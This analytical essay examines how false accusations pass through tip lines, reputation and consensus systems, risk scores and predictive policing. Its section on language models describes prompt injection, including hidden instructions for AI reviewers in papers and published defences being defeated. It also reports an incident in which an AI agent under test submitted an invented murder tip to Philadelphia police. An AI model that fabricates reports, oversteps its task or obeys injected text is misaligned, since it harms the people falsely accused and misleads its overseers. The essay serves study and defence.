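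People who are wrongly accused often cannot correct the record. A man deported after a false tip would have to contest it from another country, and may never learn about the tip. Someone killed in an airstrike cannot contest the report that named him, and if the army lists him as a militant because of that report, the listing will appear to confirm it. Relatives may protest, as the villagers of Azizabad did, but they have to persuade the organisation that carried out the attack.

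People who report others could catch some of their own errors if they were told the outcome. According to Civil Service World's *DWP rejects call for 'more ambitious' fraud and error reduction target*, the DWP declined in 2026 to tell them. The department has said that it generally has no lawful basis for giving this information to a third party. Withholding the outcome protects the privacy of the person accused, which matters most when the accusation was false. But a neighbour who mistook a woman's brother for her partner never learns of the mistake and may report her again.

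### What an audit would need

An agency can estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of all the reports it receives, including those it would normally dismiss. Suppose it gets 10,000 reports a year, acts on 2,000 and dismisses 8,000. Auditors investigate 200 from each group and find that 60 of the 200 it acted on were true, and 10 of the 200 it dismissed.

| | Reports | True in sample | Estimated true reports |
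|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 2,000 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 600 |
| Dismissed | 8,000 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1,000 (10%) |

The audit estimated that 10 percent of reports were true, whereas an agency that studied only the reports it acted on would think the figure was 30 percent. Staff had dismissed about 400 of the 1,000 true reports, but that number is rough. It could easily be anywhere between 160 and 640, because the sample included only 200 dismissed reports.

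The auditors would need to define true, false and deliberately false in advance, and to judge each report without seeing the software's score or the original decision. They could not treat an arrest as proof. They would also have to publish how many cases they could not resolve. If they found 60 of the 200 reports the agency acted on to be true and could not resolve another 40, the true share would be between 30 and 50 percent.

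At four hours per report, 400 investigations take 1,600 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which is a small workload for a national agency. The more serious objection is that auditors would investigate people the agency had decided to leave alone, and nearly all of the reports against them would be untrue. An audit is defensible only if it uses mild methods, such as checking records or asking to see a back room.

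British benefit officials already use random comparisons for related purposes. The DWP compared software that flags suspicious claims for advance payments with a randomised control group and found the software about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The comparison is useful but doesn't give an error rate, because three times a low rate may still be low. The department has no formal random programme for measuring fraud in these advances. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives the department's estimate for 2024–25 as between nothing and £60 million.

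Even a good audit would have trouble counting lies. To show that a reporter lied, auditors must know who the reporter was and what that person could have seen, and they can't learn this from an anonymous tip line. They could still measure how many of the line's reports were false.

Armies have a harder time telling which reports are false, because a strike can destroy the evidence and kill the person who could have explained it. They would have to investigate a sample of reports before acting on them, and accept that some real targets would escape in the meantime.

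## Do matching reports confirm one another?

Investigating a report takes time, so agencies often check instead whether anyone else has said the same thing. Majority votes, reliability weights and suspicion scores all rely on such agreement. A second report adds no support to the first if the second person would have made it whether or not it was true.

In the invented city, 100 of 100,000 residents belong to an armed group, and a member is 150 times as likely to be accused as an innocent resident. A single accusation is therefore right about 13 percent of the time. A second accusation from someone who reached the same conclusion independently multiplies the odds by 150 again and raises the probability to about 96 percent. But if the second accuser is the first one's cousin and repeats whatever he says, the probability stays at about 13 percent, because the cousin would have repeated the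 accusation whether or not it was true.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. Let *c* be the chance that the second person simply repeats the first accusation, and suppose that they otherwise judge for themselves. The second accusation then multiplies the odds by

(*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.002(1 − *c*))

| Chance that the second person just repeats the first | Probability that the accusation is true |
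|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 13% |

Even a small chance that one person is repeating another makes matching accusations much weaker evidence, because separate people rarely make the same false accusation by coincidence. When two false accusations match, repetition is usually the reason. If two cousins repeat the first accusation, the probability that it is true stays at 13 percent, but software that treats all three reports as independent will calculate 99.97 percent.

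Reports can also depend on each other when the reporters have never met. Two strangers might see the white van outside Marek's shop at night and both conclude that it carries rifles. The same sight has misled them both, though neither is lying or copying the other.

### Why false reports agree

Relatives and members of a faction may share an interest in the outcome. Suppose Daniel's brother and brother-in-law work in his shop and would also gain if Marek's business closed. All three could report Marek in their own words, from their own phones, without planning it together. In Hao and Duan's model of biased reporters, if opposite interests are equally common, a majority vote has the same expected error with 101 reporters as with one.

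One person can also submit matching reports from many accounts, and can open more accounts to make the claim look better confirmed.

Sometimes a single story reaches an agency through several channels. Suppose Daniel tells a customer about the rifles, and the customer tells a barber. The customer calls the tip line, and the barber mentions the story to a patrol officer, who writes a note. With Daniel's own report, the police now have three records from three sources, although only Daniel has lied. The police can also add to the rumour by searching Marek's home, because neighbours who see his broken door afterwards may sincerely report him as a gunrunner.

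Investigators can sometimes trace such reports to their origin by asking each person whether they saw the rifles or heard about them. Daniel had mentioned a customer whom the police could have questioned, but the summary of his report left the customer out. Shared mistakes can also reveal a rumour, for example if all three reports give the same wrong name for the van's driver.

### Experiments with false accounts

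Very few false accounts can be enough to mislead truth-discovery software. Fang and colleagues shifted the scores of short texts by about ten points by adding four false workers to 38 honest ones. Ten honest workers had scored each text, so by the study's formula one false worker scored each targeted text.

Cruder attacks, in which the false workers gave random or extreme scores, did less damage. The more sophisticated attack became weaker when the false workers could see fewer of the honest answers. A denouncer usually cannot see other people's reports, but there are often no honest reports to outweigh.

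*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) studied false vehicles on the navigation app Waze. Its experiments used "ghost riders", software scripts that imitated phones in moving cars. Large groups of them could overwhelm real drivers' reports. They could also follow individual users through the day and map their trips to work, shops and home, so a reporting system that accepts false participants may expose real users to surveillance.

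These attacks were possible because apps had no widely used way to confirm where a phone was. The study is more than a decade old, and Waze's defences may have changed. Apps could require evidence that a phone has been near other real phones, which a script cannot easily supply. Daniel and his relatives would still pass this test, because their phones are near other real phones every working day.

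On social media, groups use mass reporting to silence people. Many users report the same account at once, hoping the platform will suspend it. In December 2021 Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and critics of the government. Its members had used real and duplicate accounts to send hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints.

Mass reporting is most dangerous when the number of reports triggers a penalty. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder response by the messaging service Signal, which makes an account pass a "humanity check" after several reports. A real person can pass the check and keep using the account, so a false campaign achieves little. If the same number of reports led to automatic suspension, a group could remove anyone it disliked.

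Wang and colleagues interviewed five moderators and seven users about reporting on Discord, a platform for online communities. They point out that people can evade a ban by opening a new account, and that anyone can forge a screenshot by copying another user's name and picture. Ten people who submit the same screenshot therefore provide little more evidence than one. A better method is to let users forward the original message so that the platform can confirm that the accused person sent it. One authenticated message is then enough evidence, however many people complain, but the police have no such record of what was in Marek's back room.

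### When several people must accuse

An authority that distrusts single accusations may act only when several people accuse the same person. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, show how this rule, together with the severe punishments discussed earlier, can make every accusation less informative.

Suppose a manager can extort money from either or both of two workers, and each worker knows only what happened to them. Both would like to see a guilty manager punished, but a worker who accuses him risks retaliation, especially if he goes free. Either may also have a private grudge against him or a reason to protect him. A judge convicts the manager if it is likely enough that he extorted money from at least one of them. When the punishment is severe, the argument runs as follows:

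1. The judge convicts only if both workers accuse the manager. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the manager would never risk an offence. The judge would then have no reason to believe any accusation.
2. The manager therefore stops at one victim, because a second victim might supply the second accusation.
3. The victim realises that the other worker probably has nothing to report. Fearing to be the only accuser, the victim becomes less willing to speak.
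4. A worker who is not a victim thinks the other one may be, and may accuse the manager. Joining in with a false accusation then seems less risky.

When the punishment in the model is extremely severe, two accusations are hardly more likely against a guilty manager than an innocent one. The chance that the manager commits an offence approaches the certainty the judge requires, so if the judge must be 95 percent sure, the manager offends almost 95 percent of the time. If the model has only one potential victim, accusations are instead highly informative and offences are very rare.

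An appendix to *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024) shows that when the punishment is severe enough, conviction requires every witness to accuse the defendant, even if there are many. The 2020 paper finds that the accusations taken together become less informative as the number of witnesses grows.

Judging each charge separately restores the value of the accusations in this model, but it can let guilty people go free. A defendant who is 80 percent likely to have committed each of two unrelated offences is 96 percent likely to have committed at least one, yet a judge who requires 90 percent certainty about a specific offence must acquit him. A revised version of the paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), also finds that requiring both accusations can still be the best way to reduce offences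 when false accusations are likely and the authority will tolerate few wrongful convictions. The rule then limits the offender to one victim.

Another possible remedy is to keep each complaint secret until a second one arrives. Pei and Strulovici doubt that this would work, because it protects false accusers as well as honest ones.

The model applies to people who each witness a different offence, such as workers with the same abusive manager. Two neighbours who looked into Marek's back room on the same night would have seen the same thing, so if there were rifles, each could expect the other to have seen them. The result is therefore a reason to be careful with rules that count complaints about a pattern of behaviour, but not a reason to avoid seeking a second witness to a single event.

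### How Community Notes tries to measure agreement

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, is probably the most closely studied attempt to distinguish broad agreement from agreement within one faction. Contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and others rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that Meta uses the same core method, which researchers call bridging.

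The software infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. It places contributors who rate notes alike close together on a line, which on X mostly reflects political orientation, and gives each note a position too. It then models each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

- *μ* (mu) is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful.
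- *i*ᵤ measures how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both lean the same way.
- *i*ₙ is the support that remains once the other terms have explained what they can. X treats it as the note's helpfulness and usually requires it to exceed 0.40.

The fitting procedure also penalises large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on *f*ₙ. When only one side likes a note, the software therefore attributes much of the support to shared viewpoint. The table shows results from a simplified calculation with equally generous raters at positions −0.5 and 0.5, and *μ* at 0.17.

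| Ratings | Helpfulness score | Does X show the note? |
|---|---|---|
| One side says helpful, and the other has not rated the note | 0.35 | No |
| One side says helpful, and an equal number on the other side say not helpful | 0.29 | No |
| Equal numbers on both sides say helpful | 0.72 | Yes |

In this calculation, the first score would stay at 0.35 even if another thousand people from the same side supported the note. A majority vote would have approved it after the first few ratings.

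But a single group can make its accounts appear to disagree. Selvam and colleagues simulated this using X's public data up to January 2025, without touching the live system. The simulated accounts first rated other notes in ways that made them seem to hold opposing views, and could then all support the same note. Among notes with below-median scores, between 7 and 10.7 percent needed fewer than ten coordinated ratings to pass the threshold. The higher figure, which the paper's summary uses, assumes accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated ones achieved. Groups this small could not get a note past the threshold if it had scored low enough to count as unhelpful.

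They estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone accounts at about $3 a month each. The estimate covers only the core method. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, which should make repeated attacks more expensive. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know these safeguards well but also have an interest in the system looking secure.

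X has since added a defence based on this work. X recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can still rate any note, but they cannot choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, a group would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

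Coordinated raters can also suppress notes. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes using X's published code from June 2025. When about 20 percent of raters marked down every helpful note from one side, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. Where honest raters were polarised or preferred certain notes, as few as 5 percent could suppress nearly all the targeted notes.

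X has a filter that removes raters whose ratings match a note's final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked well against a few bad raters. But in simulations where bad raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, it failed once they made up about 12 percent of all raters, because their ratings then decided the outcomes used to judge them. Even with honest raters, more than 40 percent of helpful notes went unpublished in most of the conditions tested.

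*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Useful notes may appear sooner, but each note published this way depends on fewer people. The paper also notes that nobody has formally worked out what bridging guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by testing it.

### Could the rule work for accusations?

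The idea behind bridging is sound. If Marek's own brother told the police about the rifles, the police should take the report much more seriously than the same report from Daniel. But people rarely accuse their own relatives or allies, so a rule that required such reports would miss most true cases.

In an invented example, two clans are hostile to each other, and one person in a thousand belongs to an armed group. A rival clan accuses 30 percent of members and 5 percent of innocent people. People's own relatives accuse 2 percent of members and one innocent person in 10,000. An accusation from the rival clan alone is right only about 0.6 percent of the time, but if a relative independently makes the same accusation, it is right about 55 percent of the time. A police force that required accusations from both sides would protect nearly all innocent people, but it would miss about 994 of every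 1,000 members.

Tips may also provide much less data. Notes on X had received an average of about 69 ratings each by January 2025, and many raters had histories long enough for the software to infer their views, whereas a tip may have one anonymous reporter with no history. Raters on X can also check a note by following its links, but the only people who know what is in Marek's back room may be his friends or his rivals.

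More seriously, the software would have to track the disagreements that matter. Daniel and another hardware seller might vote for opposing parties, but both would gain if Marek's shop closed. Software that tracked only their politics would treat their agreement as strong evidence. Similarly, if both main political camps resent a small minority, accusations against its members could easily win support from both. Tracking more kinds of disagreement might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software could then bridge differences in tone or humour that have nothing to do with people's interests.

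The rule is more promising for events that many people can see, such as a blocked road, because reporters with different interests are easier to find. X's newer defence may be more useful for accusations, because it relies on people the system chose rather than those who came forward. The committee in Ermioni did something similar when it asked a neighbouring town about its prisoners. An agency could also choose whom to ask, but this would spread the accusation.

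### The limits of identity checks

Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as several. X requires contributors to verify a phone number, and that verification accounts for most of the $30.50 in the estimate above. A check against official identity documents, such as the one in eVorog's login, should make each false account much harder to obtain. But Selvam and colleagues point out that stricter checks also exclude legitimate contributors, and people who fear the authorities may be the first to leave.

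A clan with 200 adults can file 200 matching reports without any fake accounts, because each member can truthfully confirm who they are. So can a political party, a workplace or a street full of people with the same prejudice. Someone with money or power can also persuade real people to file reports under their own names. Agencies that advertise verified users may therefore give officials too much confidence in a large number of matching reports.

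Verified names at least let an agency look for connections between informants. If the police can see that two of Marek's accusers are related to Daniel and work in his shop, they can count all three reports as one. In a small village, though, almost everyone may be related to either the accuser or the accused, so this method could reduce fifty reports to two. It also requires the agency to keep records of informants' families, which would put those families in danger if the records leaked.

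Merging reports can also discard real evidence. A husband and wife who each saw rifles from a different window are two witnesses, even though they share a name and an address. An investigator can learn this by asking each separately what they saw, but that takes some of the staff time that counting reports was meant to save.

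## Does automation make false reports more harmful?

Defenders of automated systems say that a false report matters less when it is one item among hundreds, because a system that also holds someone's address history, job and court record does not depend on a neighbour's word. Critics say that the software keeps the lie on file and copies it to offices whose staff don't know about the quarrel behind it.

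Both can be right. If a false report affects *n* decisions about a person, and raises the chance of a wrongful action by *δ* (delta) in each, the expected number of wrongful actions is

*nδ*

A desk sergeant who hears Daniel's story once and has a 50% chance of believing it gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With software, the report might raise the chance of a search or a stop by only 3 percentage points per decision but be used in 40 decisions over ten years, which gives 40 × 0.03 = 1.2. Mixing the report with other data lowers *δ*, its effect on each decision, while storing and sharing it raises *n*, the number of decisions it affects.

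One wrong entry can spread through government databases. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the next January, and the government later revoked her visa. She did not win in court until 2014, when the judge, William Alsup, compared such an entry to a bad credit report that never goes away. The agent's error was clerical, but a lie in the same databases would have spread just as easily.

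An officer who acts on an automated lead may know nothing about its origin, as with Iraq's wanted lists. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites an immigration officer who testified that a raid followed a software lead and that he did not know what data had produced it.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software to score reports of child neglect since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. The software, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, searches county records on the people named in the call, including past child-welfare contacts and time in jail, and gives the screener a score from 1 to 20.

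The first version predicted the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years if it investigated, and the chance that someone would call about the child again within two years if it did not investigate. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

The second prediction is about what callers will do, so a caller with a grudge can make it come true by calling again. In a hypothetical county, 1,000 reported families get no investigation. Fifty of them have a hostile relative or neighbour, and in 45 of those cases that person calls again whatever happens in the home. Of the other 950, 285 get another call. If the hostile callers leave a recognisable pattern, such as several anonymous calls within a few months, the model will learn to assign their victims a 90 percent risk of another call and everyone else 30 percent. These predictions will be accurate even if the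 children in both groups are equally safe.

Each malicious call becomes both part of the history the model uses to score the family and an example of the outcome the model is trained to predict.

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool predicted how the community and the agency would behave, not whether anyone would hurt a child, and that neighbours and relatives sometimes report families out of spite. Callers also reported Black and biracial families far more often than white ones, so a model trained on calls could reflect the callers' prejudices as well as their personal disputes.

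The county replied that the score alone does not decide anything. The screener also considers the allegation, and the investigator who visits the family never sees the score. The county also said that screeners could look up a family's history before the tool existed, but did so inconsistently. The tool should be compared with that earlier practice, because a screener with no software may also take four calls about one family as a sign that something is wrong.

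The second version, which the county introduced in late 2018, stopped predicting repeat calls and kept predicting removal from home. A spiteful caller can no longer produce the predicted outcome just by calling again. But earlier reports still affect the score, and the county is unlikely to remove a child from a family that nobody has reported.

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince evaluated the first version for the county in 2019 and found that it modestly improved the choice of which children to investigate. They measured accuracy partly by whether anyone reported the child again within two months, so someone who made a second false report in that time could make a needless investigation look justified.

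A study by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues in *JAMA Pediatrics* (2020) avoids this problem by using hospital records, which callers do not control. Children with high scores went to hospital with injuries considerably more often than children with low scores. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real danger on average, but it cannot show whether a particular family's score is high because of a former partner's calls.

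Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, object that some of the tool's inputs follow people indefinitely, such as whether they have ever been in the county jail. Families cannot improve these inputs by behaving well, and few can find out what raised their score.

The tool might also protect some victims of malicious calls. If an angry neighbour reports a family that has no history with the county, a low score gives the screener a reason to leave the family alone. Nobody has published how many families the tool spared in this way or how many it exposed to an unnecessary investigation.

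### Feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software sends patrols to places where past records suggest they will find crime, and the patrols then add new records from those places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the effects of this process. Its main example is PredPol, a program that Los Angeles police used until 2020.

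The model represents the police records as balls in an urn, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, and an officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. The software then returns the ball and, if the officer discovered a crime, adds another of the same colour.

When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of patrols the software sends to each settles at a level that depends on chance and on its initial records, so the software does not learn that the rates are equal. Even a slight difference in rates makes the result worse. If an officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, the software eventually sends every patrol to B.

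A false report can give one neighbourhood the head start. Suppose A and B each have 50 records and the same crime rate, and then people who dislike the residents of B file 50 false reports about it. The police make 300 patrols a month, divided according to the records, and discover a crime on one patrol in ten. On average, the records develop like this:

| Time | Records for A | Records for B | False share of B's records | Patrols sent to B |
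|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false reports | 50 | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Just after them | 50 | 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 month later | 60 | 120 | 42% | 67% |
| 5 months later | 100 | 200 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 months later | 150 | 300 | 17% | 67% |

The software has reduced false reports from half of B's records to a sixth, but it has not reduced their effect on the patrols. If an auditor removed all 50 false reports after ten months, B would still have 250 records against A's 150 and would receive 62.5 percent of the patrols. The remaining records would all describe real crimes, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

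Deleting old records automatically does not solve this, because the newer ones arrived in the same two-to-one ratio. Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations in which every record had a 1 percent chance of being deleted each round, and the software still sent patrols to the wrong places.

### Reports from the public and discoveries by police

Incidents that the public reports affect this loop differently from incidents that police discover. An officer discovers crime only where the software sends them, but residents can call from anywhere. Ensign and colleagues therefore give the two kinds separate rates. Let *d* be the rate at which a visiting officer discovers incidents in a neighbourhood and *r* the rate at which residents report them. The software gives discoveries a weight of *w*₁ and reports a weight of *w*₂. In the long run, the share of patrols that go to A, *x*, satisfies

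*Dx*² − (*D* + *R*)*x* + *w*₂*r*ᴬ = 0

where *D* = *w*₁(*d*ᴮ − *d*ᴬ) and *R* = *w*₂(*r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ).

If the crime rate is 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, B should get two-thirds of the patrols. Software that uses only discoveries sends B all of them. If it weights discoveries and reports equally, *D* is 0.05 and *R* is 0.15, so *x* is about 0.27 and B gets 73 percent. If it uses only reports, B gets the correct 67 percent.

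Honest reports from the public therefore weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues assume that people report crime at its true rate. If A and B have the same crime rate of 10 percent, but hostile callers double the rate of reports about B, then *D* is zero and the equation becomes

*x* = *r*ᴬ/(*r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3

Neighbourhood B gets two-thirds of the patrols, regardless of how much weight the officers' discoveries are given. Officers can find the same amount of crime on every visit to either neighbourhood for years without correcting the impression, created by callers, that B has more crime. This is because they visit B twice as often and so record twice as many crimes there.

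Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for the number of visits. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the software should discard 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there. A similar method keeps every discovery but gives it less weight in places that police visit often. In the example with hostile callers and equal weights, that would lower B's share from 67 to 60 percent, because the officers' findings would now partly offset the false reports.

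Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. In a simulation of the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the top one should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. The urn model, using only discovered incidents, eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected version came close to the right share. When they simulated PredPol itself, its predictions varied greatly between runs, and the correction brought them closer to the estimated crime rates. The tests involved no real officers. Ensign and colleagues also warn that their correction might fail where reports do not follow the true crime rate, as would happen with organised false reports.

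The model also leaves out the way a police search can itself prompt new reports, as Marek's broken door might.

### Nazer

In both Allegheny County and the patrol model, software influences the decision, but a person carries it out. Iran has gone further with Nazer ("observer"), a mobile app for enforcing its compulsory headscarf rule.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described the app in a March 2025 report. Police and vetted members of the public can report a vehicle in which they say a woman had her hair uncovered, entering the licence plate, place and time. The system flags the vehicle to police and texts its registered owner in real time, warning that police may impound it if the owner ignores such warnings. In September 2024, the authorities extended the app to women in ambulances, taxis and public transport.

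A warning sent to a vehicle's owner in real time leaves little opportunity to check the report. The owner may be the father or employer of the woman reported, or a taxi driver who has never seen her before, and may put pressure on her or refuse to carry her again. A false report can therefore harm her even if the police never look at it. The accused also has almost no way to disprove it, since few people can show what a passenger was wearing on a particular afternoon.

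Text warnings are cheap enough for a state to send in enormous numbers. In June 2023, according to Amnesty International, Iranian police announced that they had sent almost a million in two months to people whose cars had carried unveiled women. They had also temporarily ordered about 133,000 vehicles off the road and impounded about 2,000. These figures show that for most recipients the message was the only official action. They do not measure how much Nazer's users contributed, because they predate the app's expansion and include cases from other sources, such as cameras.

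Vetting users makes it harder for opponents to flood the Nazer app with false reports. But the authorities vet for loyalty, and a loyal user can still falsely report a neighbour over a grudge. Police may check such a user's reports less because they trust the vetting. Nobody has published an estimate of how many Nazer reports are false.

### Errors by language models

Language models, such as the one used for the US immigration tip line, can also introduce errors into a report before any official reads it. The best evidence on these errors comes from science and medicine.

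Summaries tend to leave out the uncertainty in their sources. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). The models often omitted limits that the original papers had placed on their findings. Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate made such generalisations more common.

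The summary of Daniel's tip had the same fault, but omitting a source's doubts probably does more damage to honest reports than to lies. A resident who writes "I may be wrong, but I think I saw a rifle case" has described weak evidence fairly. If the software summarizes this as the resident having seen a rifle, it has produced a false accusation that the resident never made. A liar is less likely to express doubts that the software could omit.

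The style of a message can also affect how urgent a model rates it. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, uncertain phrases or dramatic language. The four models they tested became 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Dramatic language had one of the largest effects, although it might have been expected to make a case seem more urgent. An agency therefore cannot assume that it knows the direction of a model's bias.

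Comments from other people can influence triage too. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer medical service, on cases written by doctors. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also changed when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Tips consist almost entirely of one person's description of another, so an agency would need to test for this effect on its own tips before letting a model rank them. Newer models may do better, but only such a test would show by how much.

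A more serious weakness is that a model may treat part of a submission as an instruction. The model receives the agency's directions and the reporter's words together as text and does not reliably distinguish between them. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never be able to remove the weakness completely.

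Defences have also performed better in their developers' tests than against determined attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve published defences against this and related attacks, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. How much this matters for a tip line depends on what its model can do. A model that can only suggest a category can put a tip in the wrong queue, but one that can also close tips or send alerts could suppress an honest report or send officers to an innocent person's home.

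Software at the intake stage could also improve reports. Daniel's web form asked him for a category, but a language model could have asked whether he had seen the rifles himself. He might have lied again, but an honest witness would have had a chance to distinguish what they saw from what they had heard. An agency can get this benefit and still show its analysts the reporter's original words.

### The Philadelphia murder tip

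Software can now submit reports as well as process them. On 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, was testing. The test required the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited several actions, including logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

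The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and said the writer remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip also asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

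This was an accident involving an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with little supervision), not a social attack. The tip was not motivated by a grudge and did not name a suspect. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It grouped the incident with other unintended actions by its models and said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

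New Vision's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam, stayed in the website's records, and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it. Police therefore had at least two checks between the web form and a detective.

Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is hard to judge how well that filter works. If it caught the tip because the contact fields were blank, it might also discard tips from witnesses who are afraid to give their names. If the vague wording was the reason, a detailed lie like Daniel's would probably pass. Nobody has published how many honest tips the filter discards, and one correct result is weak evidence of how often it wrongly rejects or accepts tips.

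The filter also did not alert the police to the tip. They learned of it from Anthropic and only then found it in the website's records, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified the department on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had passed the filter, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a person nobody had seen.

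Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step for future tests and turned off internet access in its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. These measures cover only one company's tests, and many members of the public now use agents that can fill in forms, so tip lines need their own protection. Checking that a person is present would stop many accidental submissions, but not deliberate false reports by people.

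### When data exposes a false accusation

Stored data can also clear people. In 2020 Eleanor Williams, a young woman in the English town of Barrow-in-Furness, claimed on Facebook that a grooming gang had beaten and trafficked her. She had accused several local men by name. Police compared her accounts with phone, bank and camera records. She had said one of the men, Mohammed Ramzan, trafficked her to Amsterdam, but his bank card showed he had been shopping in Barrow at the time. Shop cameras had recorded her buying the hammer that prosecutors said she used to injure herself. In 2023 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for perverting the course of justice.

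This is good evidence for combining data sources, because Williams knew some of the men and could give plausible details about them. A detective who relied on interviews might have had only her word against theirs. But the records helped only after detectives investigated her claims. Another man she accused, Jordan Trengove, had already spent 73 days in prison awaiting trial.

Investigators can also use logs to identify the accuser. In January 2024, staff at a high school near Baltimore received a recording in which their principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Experts concluded that the recording was AI-generated. Police traced the email account behind it to the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom the principal had been investigating over a payment. Darien accepted a conviction in 2025 without admitting guilt. The police took about three months to make an arrest,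 during which the principal received threats and had to stay away from work.

Independent records could contradict the Barrow accusation because it included a time and a place. Daniel's claim is about the contents of a closed room. Bank and phone records might show where Marek was on Tuesday nights, but not what was in his boxes. More data helps Marek only if some of it, such as the paint supplier's delivery notes, bears on the rifles.

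These cases also became known because the data exposed the lie. When a liar chooses details that agree with the records, the result looks like a successful investigation, and nobody writes about it as a failure of data fusion. Published examples therefore cannot show whether data more often exposes lies or appears to confirm them.

Software offers one protection that a paper file lacks. If the police label every summary, score and alert that used Daniel's report, they can find and withdraw them all once they learn that he lied. This reduces *n* in the earlier formula for every decision that the police have not yet made. To undo the effect on patrols, they would also have to trace the genuine incidents that officers discovered only because a false report had sent them there. In the two-neighbourhood example, officers discover 200 genuine crimes in B over ten months. They would have discovered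 150 if patrols had been split equally, so about a quarter of the 200 records exist because of the lies.

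## Does human review stop a false report before it does harm?

Agencies that act on automated scores usually answer criticism by saying that a person approves each decision. An officer approved the search of Marek's shop, but nothing the officer saw could have shown that Daniel was lying.

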